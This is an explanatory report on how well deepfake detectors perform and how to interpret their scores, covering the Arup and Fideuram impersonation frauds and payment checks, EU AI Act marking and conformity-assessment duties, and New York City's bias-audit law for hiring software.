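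Accuracy is a poor measure here because most of the collection was fake. A program that called every item fake would have correctly classified about 92% of the images and 84% of the videos, and no commercial video tool reached 84%. The collection had only 18 genuine images, so even a tool that wrongly flagged none of them could have a false positive rate of 15% on genuine images in general.

*LAION-Mobile* (2026) provides much better evidence on false alarms because it tested detectors on a million genuine smartphone photos. Some detectors raised almost no false alarms at their default threshold, but flagged more than half of the real photos after the researchers reset the thresholds to suit modern fakes. The best AUC on modern AI images was 0.624. Phones now sharpen photos and merge several exposures, which may leave traces similar to those left by an image generator.

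### Seven recent video generators

Most of the fakes in these two collections date from 2024 or earlier. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on newer ones in *DF26*. They took 271 real clips of one person speaking and used seven recent video generators to make 2,420 imitations, either from a written description of each clip or from its first frame. Every clip was silent, five seconds long and the same resolution, which removed some of the shortcuts detectors could use.

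The researchers tested nine detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of altered faces. The detectors' AUCs ranged from 0.756 to 0.943 on Celeb-DF++, a recent collection of face swaps and animated faces, and from 0.440 to 0.697 on the new clips.

People also found the new fakes harder to spot. In 232 sessions, volunteers, mostly from technical universities, caught 52.6% of the fakes and recognised 76.0% of the real clips. Someone flagging clips at random, with the same 24% false positive rate, would have caught only 24% of the fakes, so the volunteers did better than the researchers suggest in calling 52.6% barely above chance. Averaged over real and fake clips, the volunteers were right 64% of the time, compared with 75% on Celeb-DF++. They had no sound or context, so the result may not apply to viewers who know the speaker.

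*SynthForensics* (2026) found a similar decline among viewers, who flagged 31% to 45% of its recent synthetic videos, compared with 68% to 92% of the clips from nine other collections of generated video.

The overall figures hide large differences between generators. These four examples compare the volunteers with two of the better detectors:

| Generator | Fakes people caught | AUC of GenD-PE | AUC of PwTF-DVD |
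|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 76.5% | 0.665 | 0.345 |
| Veo 3.1 | 47.5% | 0.766 | 0.267 |
| Wan 2.2, from text | 52.1% | 0.586 | 0.929 |
| LTX 2.3, from a first frame | 25.2% | 0.815 | 0.795 |

PwTF-DVD was excellent on one generator and worse than guessing on two others, where it tended to rate the fakes as more genuine than the real clips. The volunteers could not tell LTX clips from real ones, flagging both about equally often, but both detectors did fairly well on them. The volunteers did better than the detectors on Grok Imagine clips. A person and a detector might therefore catch more fakes together than either alone, but the study did not test this. A user who doesn't know which generator made a clip also won't know whether to believe the person or the detector.

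### Whether benchmarks reward forensic skill

A high score on a laboratory collection may be weak evidence of forensic skill. Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined this in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* by testing how well a very simple method would do. They took a general-purpose video model that had never been trained to spot deepfakes and left it unchanged. Using real videos and fakes from a single generator, they fitted a linear classifier, which only takes a weighted sum of the model's output numbers.

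On a benchmark with 31 generators, this simple classifier had an average AUC of 0.885. The best specialised detector had 0.898, but eight of the top ten did worse than the classifier. On face images, the classifier reached 0.797, compared with 0.830 for the best specialised detector. On an older speech benchmark, the classifier had an error rate of 4.8%, while the best single system had 4.0%.

Pagon and colleagues rightly conclude that if a specialised detector barely beats the simple method, its developers still have to show that it works where the simple method fails. Their broader conclusion, that these benchmarks largely reward a general understanding of video, images or speech, goes a little too far. A general-purpose model may happen to represent genuine traces of forgery, and a classifier that uses those traces is doing forensic analysis.

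The audit also found that the number of generators in a benchmark can be misleading, because several generators that leave similar traces provide little more evidence than one. The simple classifier's AUC ranged from 0.63 to 1 and was highest on generators whose output resembled the fakes it had trained on.

Researchers can also exaggerate a detector's ability by the way they average its results. They commonly calculate the AUC separately for each collection and report the mean. Nguyen, Radoi and colleagues (2026), in *When AUC Misleads*, object that a detector in use receives a mixture of sources. Suppose it scores items as follows:

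| | Real | Fake |
|---|---|---|
| Blurry clips | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Sharp clips | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Within each row the fakes outrank the real clips, so both AUCs and their average are 1. But when the clips are mixed, the sharp real ones outrank the blurry fakes. If all four kinds are equally common, the AUC drops to 0.75, and no single threshold classifies more than three of the four kinds correctly.

Nguyen and colleagues propose a measure that also accounts for how far apart detectors' scores for real and fake items are. Across seven collections, the ordinary average consistently overstated how well detectors did on the combined data. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) similarly warns that a single error rate for a pool of mostly clean, read speech can hide voice detectors' failures in other conditions.

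### What better detectors gain

Developers and researchers can fairly reply that many of these tests used old detectors, and that retraining, combining several detectors or buying a commercial one gives better results. The evidence partly supports this.

Shykula and colleagues retrained their best detector on clips from one open-source generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, and tested it on different kinds of scene. Its average AUC rose from 0.760 to 0.823. It improved from 0.665 to 0.968 on Grok Imagine and from 0.766 to 0.956 on Veo, although it had not trained on either. But it did not improve on Kling, and it fell from 0.865 to 0.670 on LTX clips made from a first frame. Retraining it on LTX clips instead lowered the average to 0.723. New training data can therefore greatly improve a detector on some generators and make it worse on others, so a developer has to test the effects of each new dataset.

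Training on damaged images makes detectors more robust. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which the images had been blurred, compressed or covered with noise, and the hidden tests included kinds of damage missing from the training set. The organisers checked the leading entries on 1,000 images the teams had never seen. The winner had an AUC of 0.917 and the seventh-placed team 0.762. The top teams used large general-purpose models, combinations of detectors and training on damaged images. All the fakes were face swaps or altered expressions, so the contest did not test these methods on fully generated scenes.

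The contest results don't separate the effect of training on damaged images from everything else the teams did. One entrant's paper, *Robust Deepfake Detection* (2026), comes closer to isolating it. A basic version of the entrant's system, trained without damaged images, had an AUC below 0.60 on images with several kinds of heavy damage at once, while the full system had about 0.70. Some of that gain may come from combining several models, which only the full system did.

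Combining detectors produced one of the highest scores. *Honest Fusion Evaluation for Cross-Domain Deepfake Detection* (2026) merged the scores of four detectors and reported AUCs between 0.946 and 0.949, almost regardless of the method used. The researchers held back whole families of related datasets for testing, since a new version of a dataset often resembles the old one. This test is stricter than most, but a new family of research data may still be easier to classify than new media on social platforms.

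For commercial tools, the results from Chandra and colleagues and from Lin and colleagues are more useful than the vendors' own figures, which outsiders rarely verify, according to *VendorBench-100* (2026). Both support paying for a good image detector. The case is weaker for video, where the best commercial AUCs were 0.79 and 0.78.

None of the commercial models that Chandra and colleagues tested reached 90% accuracy, the minimum the researchers would expect from a trained human analyst. The best models correctly classified 89% of the audio, 82% of the images and 78% of the videos.

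### Reading a single score

A detector's score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that an item is fake only if its scores match the real frequencies. Developers can adjust a detector to achieve this, but the match may not hold for media from other generators. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) made this adjustment using generators that a detector handled well. The stated probabilities were off by an average of about 3 percentage points on those generators, but by 45 on others where the detector did little better than guessing. Someone with a single suspicious video usually doesn't know which generator made it, and so can't tell which of these errors to expect.

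Error rates are a better guide to how much a result should change someone's mind. A flag multiplies the odds that an item is fake by the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. A pass multiplies them by the share of fakes the detector misses divided by the share of real items it passes. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of real items and catches 60% of fake images and 25% of fake videos:

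| | After a flag | After a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Image | odds × 60 | odds × 0.40 |
| Video | odds × 25 | odds × 0.76 |

If a video has an even chance of being fake, a flag from this detector raises that chance to 96%, while a pass lowers it only to 43%. Both figures assume that the detector's error rates hold for that video. A pass could be almost worthless for a video made with a new generator, and a flag could be much less reliable for a heavily processed phone recording.

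Even a correct verdict shows only whether AI made or altered the item. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) argues that benchmarks for synthetic media cannot support claims about preventing deception. Lin and colleagues describe genuine war footage with a caption that places it in another country. A detector would be right to pass the footage, but the post would still mislead people.

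Chandra and colleagues labelled their collection by searching for the original recording, checking whether its source was trustworthy, and looking for visible or audible signs of manipulation. They also used commercial detectors for some of the audio, but never labelled a recording based only on a detector's result.

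## The Arup video-call fraud: what a detector can add to a payment check

An employee on a live video call with the boss may have only minutes to judge whether it is real, while someone who doubts a video on social media can take time to look for the original. In early 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, got a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. He was suspicious, but then he joined a video call with deepfakes of the finance chief and other colleagues. According to Fortune (2024), he put his doubts aside and sent the fraudsters HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) in 15 transfers. Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024) reports that the money had gone by the time police heard of the fraud on 29 January.

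In February 2026, a larger fraud succeeded without video. The chairman of Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's biggest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp request that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive. A caller using a senior lawyer's cloned voice then confirmed the request. The chairman had his finance department send €95 million abroad, mainly to China and Hong Kong. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), which relies on two unnamed sources, also reports that about €53 million came back and some €36 million is still missing. In 2025, fraudsters imitating an Italian minister's voice obtained nearly €1 million from the businessman Massimo Moratti, who later got it back.

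The FBI's report on online crime in 2025 was its first to count AI-related losses separately. They came to $893 million, mostly from investment scams, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The category closest to Arup's case is business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to get a payment. The FBI's complaint centre, IC3, puts total losses in that category at $3 billion, with AI known to have played a part in just over $30 million. The FBI says its AI figures may be too low, and victims can't report a cloned voice if they didn't realise it was cloned. A single fraud the size of Arup's would also nearly double the $30 million, so that figure is a poor guide to what one company could lose.

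### Nine fakes and a thousand false alarms

Suppose a company screens 100,000 calls a year, 10 of them fake. Its detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls. These rates are generous given how detectors have performed on real-world video. The detector will find 9 fakes and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in 100 will be correct. At ten minutes per flag, staff will spend about 168 hours checking them, roughly a month's work for one person. They may also stop taking the warnings seriously after the first hundred false alarms.

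Most of those calls could never have cost the company much. It can improve the odds by checking only calls in which someone asks for a payment, or only those in which the payment is large or unusual, such as a first transfer to a foreign account:

| Calls checked | Fakes among them | Fakes flagged | Genuine calls flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
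| 1,000 with a payment request | 10 | 9 | 10 | 48% |
| 100 with a large or unusual request | 8 | 7 | 1 | 89% |

The detector is equally accurate in all three rows. In the last row, the company never checks two of the fakes, because those callers asked for ordinary sums. Fraudsters who know the limit can also split a payment to stay below it. Arup's 15 transfers averaged about $1.7 million, so a company that examined only transfers above $2 million could have missed many of them. The limit should therefore apply to the total sent to a new account or requested by one person.

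### Choosing a threshold from the costs

To choose between thresholds, the company can estimate what each would cost over a year:

expected cost = missed fakes × cost of a missed fake + false alarms × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a missed fake costs $100,000 on average, a false alarm costs $50 in staff time and delay, and staff who follow up a flag always expose the fake. Without a detector or any other check, the 10 fakes would cost $1 million. With one, the cost depends on the threshold and on which calls the company checks:

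| Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Cost if all 100,000 calls are checked | Cost if 1,000 payment calls are checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 95% | 5% | $300,000 | $52,000 |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | $150,000 | $100,000 |
| Strict | 60% | 0.1% | $405,000 | $400,000 |

The middle threshold is cheapest when a company checks all calls. When it checks only payment calls, the loose threshold is better, because wrongly flagging 5% of them produces only about 50 false alarms. A company that narrows the range of calls it checks should therefore usually loosen the threshold too.

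The cost of a missed fake is the hardest number to estimate, because one loss like Arup's equals about 250 average losses in this example. The company should repeat the calculation with a higher figure to see whether its choice changes. Here the choice changes if a missed fake costs $1 million, because the loose threshold is then cheapest even for all 100,000 calls.

The error rates are also uncertain. Lin and colleagues point out that users of detectors rarely know for certain which items were fake, so they have little data for setting a threshold. A threshold that works well now may also fail on next year's fakes.

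### Testing on the company's own calls

A vendor's accuracy figure isn't enough to judge a detector. Ricardo Amper, the chief executive of Incode, wrote in The Hacker News that his company's detector had the best video accuracy of the commercial tools that Lin and colleagues tested, at 77%. Labelling every video fake would have been about 84% accurate. Amper left out the detector's AUC, which was 0.45 on videos and 0.53 on images, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

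Amper also reports that in 1.4 million identity checks, the detector caught 24,360 fraudulent sessions that other systems had missed. He does not say how many genuine customers it flagged, so a buyer can't work out what share of its flags would be correct. Neither set of results comes from payment calls.

A company can measure the false positive rate on its own calls fairly cheaply by running the detector in silent mode for a few weeks, with employees' consent. Nearly all the calls will be genuine, so the share flagged is a close estimate of the false positive rate. If the detector flags 30 of 3,000 calls, the true rate is probably between 0.7% and 1.4%. The company should also compare rates across phone lines, weak connections, languages and accents, in case the detector keeps flagging the same group of people.

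Measuring sensitivity takes more work because the company has to make its own fakes. It can ask a few executives for permission to clone their faces and voices with several current generators, then play the fakes through the systems its staff use for calls. If the detector catches 90 of 100 fakes, its sensitivity to fakes of this kind is probably between 82% and 95%. It could be far lower for a generator the company did not try.

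These results go out of date. Lin and colleagues suspect that the US defence programme's detectors did badly partly because updates stopped when the programme ended. Vendors update commercial tools, which can raise or lower their error rates. The company can reasonably retest every three months, and also whenever the vendor updates the detector, the company changes its calling software, or a powerful new generator becomes popular. Between tests, it can chart the share of calls flagged each week, as a hospital can with its sepsis alerts.

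### Checks that work even if the fake is perfect

The simplest protection is to hang up and call the person back on a number from the company's own directory, never one the caller has supplied. Even a fraudster who can imitate the finance chief perfectly can't answer the finance chief's phone unless he has also taken over the line or altered the directory. Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m* reports that the fraud came to light only when someone contacted headquarters. At Fideuram, the lawyer's call that seemed to confirm the chief executive's message came from the fraudsters.

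Calling back also takes little staff time. In the example above, calling back all 1,000 people who asked for a payment would take about 167 hours at ten minutes each. Following up the flags from screening all 100,000 calls would take just as long, and would miss one of the ten fakes because the detector would not flag it.

Staff should call back even when the detector has passed the call. Among the 1,000 payment calls, a pass lowers the chance of a fake from 1% to about 0.1%. For a $25 million request, that still leaves an expected loss of about $25,000, while calling back takes ten minutes. The rule must also apply to the most senior people, because at Fideuram the chairman himself believed the request.

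A second approver helps only if they check the request separately. If two people each independently miss one fraud in ten, they will both miss only one in a hundred. If the second person trusts the first, or attends the same faked video call, the pair will still miss about one in ten. Fideuram's chairman involved his finance department, but colleagues who only confirm that the chairman gave an order will let a fraud through.

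A short delay before large payments to new accounts would give staff time to make these checks and the bank time to notice something odd. Fideuram soon spotted irregularities in its transfers and alerted banks and authorities abroad, but by then it had to chase the money through several countries.

The detector therefore has a smaller role. It can check calls that the payment rules don't cover, such as password requests and video job interviews. iTnews reports that the FBI has described applicants using faked voices in interviews to get into company networks. A detector can also support an employee's doubts. Arup's employee was suspicious before the video call, and a warning on his screen might have kept him suspicious. A green tick might have reassured him, so it would be safer to show staff only the warnings.

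### Provenance and the EU's marking duty

Provenance is a record of where a piece of media came from, and its two main forms are signed metadata and watermarks. The best-known system of signed metadata is Content Credentials, from the industry coalition C2PA. A camera or AI tool records what made the file and calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content. It then signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the content and its record haven't changed since signing. A watermark is a faint pattern in the image or sound itself that people don't notice but a matching program can read.

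Metadata and watermarks are both easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't keep the original file's metadata, and many platforms strip it from uploads. A watermark often survives these steps, but heavy compression or filming a screen can destroy it, and attackers can remove it on purpose. People who run an open-source generator on their own computers can often turn the marking off. Live calls are even harder to label, because there is usually no finished file to carry the metadata.

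A valid AI mark is good evidence that AI made or altered a recording, although the alteration may be as harmless as removing background noise. The absence of a mark does not prove that a recording is genuine. If 60% of fakes carried a readable mark, not finding one would multiply the odds of a fake by 0.4. But fraudsters can choose tools that leave no mark, and if none of their fakes carries one, its absence does not change the odds. Lin and colleagues warn that labelling schemes could falsely reassure people that unmarked content is trustworthy.

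Marks should nevertheless become more common, because EU law now requires them. Under Article 50(2) of the AI Act, providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output as artificial in a form that software can read. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to those already on the market since 2 December, according to the dates in Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Deployers have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes of real people, places or events, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains.

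Providers that break the marking rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. According to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission confirms transparency code of practice as adequate*, the EU's code of practice generally calls for several layers of marking. This makes sense because a watermark may survive when the metadata is lost.

Article 50 still covers open-source generators, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But the law can't stop a criminal from altering a copy of a generator so that it doesn't mark its output, and fraudsters are unlikely to disclose their own deepfakes. The law firm Cobalt says providers also don't have to mark content that was in circulation before 2 August 2026, so unmarked AI media will remain common even if every provider complies.

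## New York City's required bias audits of hiring software

Job applicants can't test the software that ranks their applications. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have an outside auditor compare how such software treats men and women, and people of different races. The city passed the law in 2021 and has enforced it since 5 July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

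### What employers must do

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), software meets that test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other evidence. Software that searches a bank of résumés for people to invite to apply is exempt, according to Fox Rothschild's *New NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection FAQ*.

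An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool. Candidates can ask for another form of assessment, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law, such as a disability law, requires it.

Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation could cost up to $547,500 a year. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant. It also doesn't require an employer to fix or stop using a tool that does badly in the audit.

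### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of one group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If the software selects 42 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men, the women's impact ratio is 0.42/0.60 = 0.70. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

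A low ratio can also be due to chance. Suppose the software treats everyone alike and gives each applicant a 50% chance of selection. The lower of the two groups' ratios would then come out as follows:

| Applicants in each group | Chance of a ratio below 0.8 | Chance of a ratio of 0.70 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 44% |
| 100 | 11% | 1% |

A ratio of 0.70 is therefore fairly strong evidence of a real difference when each group has 100 applicants, but very weak evidence when each has ten. With groups of ten, one person can change the verdict. If the software selects four women and six men, the ratio is 0.67, but selecting one more woman raises it to 0.83.

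The city lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This guards only crudely against chance results, because the threshold depends on a group's share of the data rather than its size. An audit of 500 applicants would have to include a group of ten, while an audit of 100,000 could omit a group of 1,900. Wright and colleagues found that employers had left out 20% of impact ratios under this rule, mostly for Indigenous groups.

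Many tools score people instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, although an employer may interview only the top few. Imagine that 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men score above the median, but the employer interviews only the top 20, made up of 5 women and 15 men. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's would be 1 in the audit but 0.33 for interviews.

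### How many audits appeared

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits from 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The employers were a random sample from a list made up mainly of companies that had hired Cornell University graduates. The team found 18 posted audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

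The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used a covered tool, and others may have posted an audit where the students couldn't find it or notified candidates by email. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

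A longer search found more audits, but still not many. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching and by November 2024 had collected 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. The law requires a new audit each year for any tool still in use, but they found 2024 successors for only 13 of their 25 reports from 2023.

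### Why so few

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Two companies using the same software can reach different answers because coverage depends on how much weight each gives the software's score. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with 17 auditors and other experts, found that industry lobbying had narrowed the law's definition of covered tools until most companies considered theirs exempt. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the law places no duties on the companies that sell the software, because most are outside the city's jurisdiction.

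The city also keeps no public register of audits. An employer that uses hiring software but posts no audit results looks the same as one that doesn't use the software, so a job seeker who suspects a violation has little evidence to include in a complaint.

Employers with a bad result have a further reason not to publish it, since a ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue. Wright and colleagues think lawyers may advise clients that breaking the city's law is less risky than supplying this evidence. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

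If employers hide bad results, the published ones will make the tools look fairer than they are. In Wright and colleagues' collection, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet some auditors said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would fail the four-fifths rule. Gerchick and colleagues report that 53% of the audits in their larger collection had at least one ratio below 0.8. The low share of ratios in the first collection and the high share of audits in the second may be compatible, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios. If 2% of ratios are low and independent of each other, an audit with 30 of them has about a 45% chance of containing at least one low ratio. Some employers therefore publish unflattering figures, but nobody knows how many others have withheld them.

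### How the city checked

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement and called that enforcement "ineffective". State auditors made test calls to 311, the city's information and complaints line, and 75% never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was advised to complain to the employer accused of the violation.

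The auditors also rechecked 32 companies that the department had already reviewed. The department had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and how companies had posted the results. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The comparison covers only companies that had published an audit.

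The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising better handling of complaints, closer reviews of audits and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported. Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, say the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement.

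The department has since become more assertive. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who made algorithmic decisions an early priority. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees. More staff will help only if the department also starts looking for employers that use covered tools but post nothing.

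### What an audit leaves out

A Local Law 144 audit covers sex, race and combinations of the two, but not age or disability. The first US settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants, a fault that an audit under the New York law would not have tested for.

The audit also doesn't have to test validity, meaning whether the software picks people who will do the job well. Given enough applicants, a program that chose among them at random would have impact ratios close to 1, but it would be useless to the employer.

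A yearly audit can miss drift, model updates and changes to the employer's passing score that occur between audits. Gerchick and colleagues had trouble interpreting changes between the 2023 and 2024 audits because they could not tell from the reports whether the tool itself had changed.

Even the required figures are often unreliable because many applicants don't state their race or sex. Suppose the software selects 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, and rejects another 50 people whose sex is unknown. The reported impact ratio is 1. If those 50 were all women, the women's selection rate would be 50/150, or 33%, and their impact ratio 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of worst-case calculation for the published audits that gave the number of applicants with missing data, and found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. It is unlikely that all the applicants with missing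 data belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%.

Some audits use no data from real applicants. The rules allow "test data" when an employer has too little of its own, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores tend to produce ratios near 1 however biased the real tool is, so such an audit doesn't measure the tool's bias.

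Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. This gives them larger samples, but it can hide what happens at any one company. Gerchick and colleagues think it likely that reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies included results from the same analyses. Readers usually couldn't tell how much of a report's data came from the employer that posted it.

Auditors told Groves and colleagues that they struggled to get data from employers and vendors. They also disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. The law bars auditors with a financial stake in the employer or the product, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor, which creates its own incentives. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, add that the rules largely let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how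 to interpret it. Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same tool and report different results. Auditors also calculate impact ratios differently. By definition an impact ratio cannot exceed 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one that did, generally because auditors had chosen the comparison group differently.

### The case for the law

The law's critics also credit it with some achievements. Employers that accept they are covered now have a specific, measurable duty, and at least 11 firms have carried out the audits. Wright and colleagues argue that the law is most likely to work by making employers measure their results and ask whether they need the software. One employer told them it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. Avoiding the software could reduce algorithmic bias without reducing discrimination, since the people who replace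 it may be biased too.

The law's main strength is that it makes audit results public. Researchers could discover the random test data and the missing applicants only because employers had to post their audits, which also let state auditors recheck the city's work. Most of the proposed changes would build on this disclosure. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the city before using a tool, keep old audits online, and give the tool's version number. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any software that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight employers say they give the results. That change would probably increase the number of audits the most, because it would remove employers' easiest way to avoid them.

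### What later laws kept and dropped

Illinois and Connecticut have kept the duty to tell people about the software but not the compulsory audit. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) sets out how the three laws differ:

| | New York City | Illinois | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | July 2023 | January 2026 | October 2027 |
| Independent audit | Every year | Not required | Not required |
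| Notice | To candidates | To employees | To applicants and employees |
| Discrimination | Audit law sets no limit | Bans AI use with a discriminatory effect | Using a tool is no defence to a claim |

The Illinois law goes further than New York's by prohibiting the discriminatory result itself. It also bans using zip codes as a stand-in for race or other protected traits, but the state has postponed the rules that would specify what its notices must contain.

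Connecticut's definition is broader than New York's because it covers software whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, even if other criteria count for more. Connecticut also lets courts consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, which gives employers a reason to test their software. Under New York's law, employers with bad results have a reason to hide them. Connecticut employers don't have to publish their tests, though, so researchers will have no collection of audits to check.

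## The EU AI Act: monitoring duties and who needs an outside assessor

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts most of the duties on the provider that sells the software and lets that provider do the checking itself, whereas New York City makes employers bring in an outside auditor for their hiring software. The Act also covers far more than hiring. Before selling any high-risk system, a provider must show that the system meets requirements for risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and security, among others. The provider must then monitor the system for as long as it is in use.

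These requirements do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by 16 months for the uses the Act lists and by a year for AI in regulated products.

### Who checks what

A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Its use may be on a list that includes biometrics, education, employment, credit scoring and law enforcement. Or it may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs outside assessment under other EU law, as many medical devices do.

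Article 43 determines who checks the system against the requirements. Where the check has to come from outside, a notified body usually does it. This is an assessor, often a private company, that an EU country has authorised to check products against EU law. The European Commission's *Article 43* page and the amending law give these routes:

| System | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
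| Hiring, credit, education and other listed uses, except biometrics | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, harmonised standards fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | Whoever the product's own law requires | 2 August 2028 |

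Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Where a standard is lacking, the Commission can issue "common specifications", and following them creates the same presumption.

### A hiring tool, checked by its provider

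A company that sells software for ranking job applicants must first decide whether the software is high-risk. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that a listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task and does not materially influence decisions. Many New York employers avoid their city's law with a similar argument, but a provider that uses it in the EU must write down its reasoning, show it to the authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. Systems that profile people cannot use the exemption, and software that ranks applicants almost certainly profiles them.

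The company then follows the procedure for internal control, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*:

1. It verifies that its quality management system, the set of procedures by which it designs, tests and maintains its software, meets the Act's standard.
2. It examines the tool's technical documentation to see whether the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
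3. It verifies that the way it developed the tool, and the way it plans to monitor it, match the documentation.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years, puts the CE mark on the product and enters the tool in the EU database.

Nobody outside the company has to read the file before the tool goes on sale. The Act also sets no minimum accuracy and has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, so unless a standard specifies thresholds, the company chooses its own and judges whether the tool meets them.

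The company needs to know applicants' race to test for racial bias, and missing race data undermined many of New York's audits. The amended Act lets providers use such sensitive data to find and correct bias, but only if anonymised or synthetic data would not work. The company has to delete the data afterwards and may not let other parties see them. These rules protect applicants but could also stop an outside auditor from repeating the calculation.

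### A face-recognition system, checked by a notified body

Now take a company whose software searches a football stadium's cameras for banned supporters. If it has applied harmonised standards in full, it can assess itself just as the hiring company does. In July 2026 the standards were still late, which was one of the reasons for the postponement. Without them, and without common specifications, the company has to use a notified body. The steps are on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page:

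1. The company applies to a notified body of its choice and declares that it has not lodged the same application with another. (For a system that the police or immigration authorities will use, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.)
2. The notified body assesses the company's quality management system.
3. It examines the technical documentation, with full access to the training and test data where it needs them. It can demand further tests, and if the company's tests do not satisfy it, it has to run its own.
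4. If all other reasonable means have failed to settle whether the system complies, it can also get access to the trained model, including its parameters.
5. It issues a certificate or refuses one and gives reasons. If the training data were at fault, the company has to retrain the system before it applies again.
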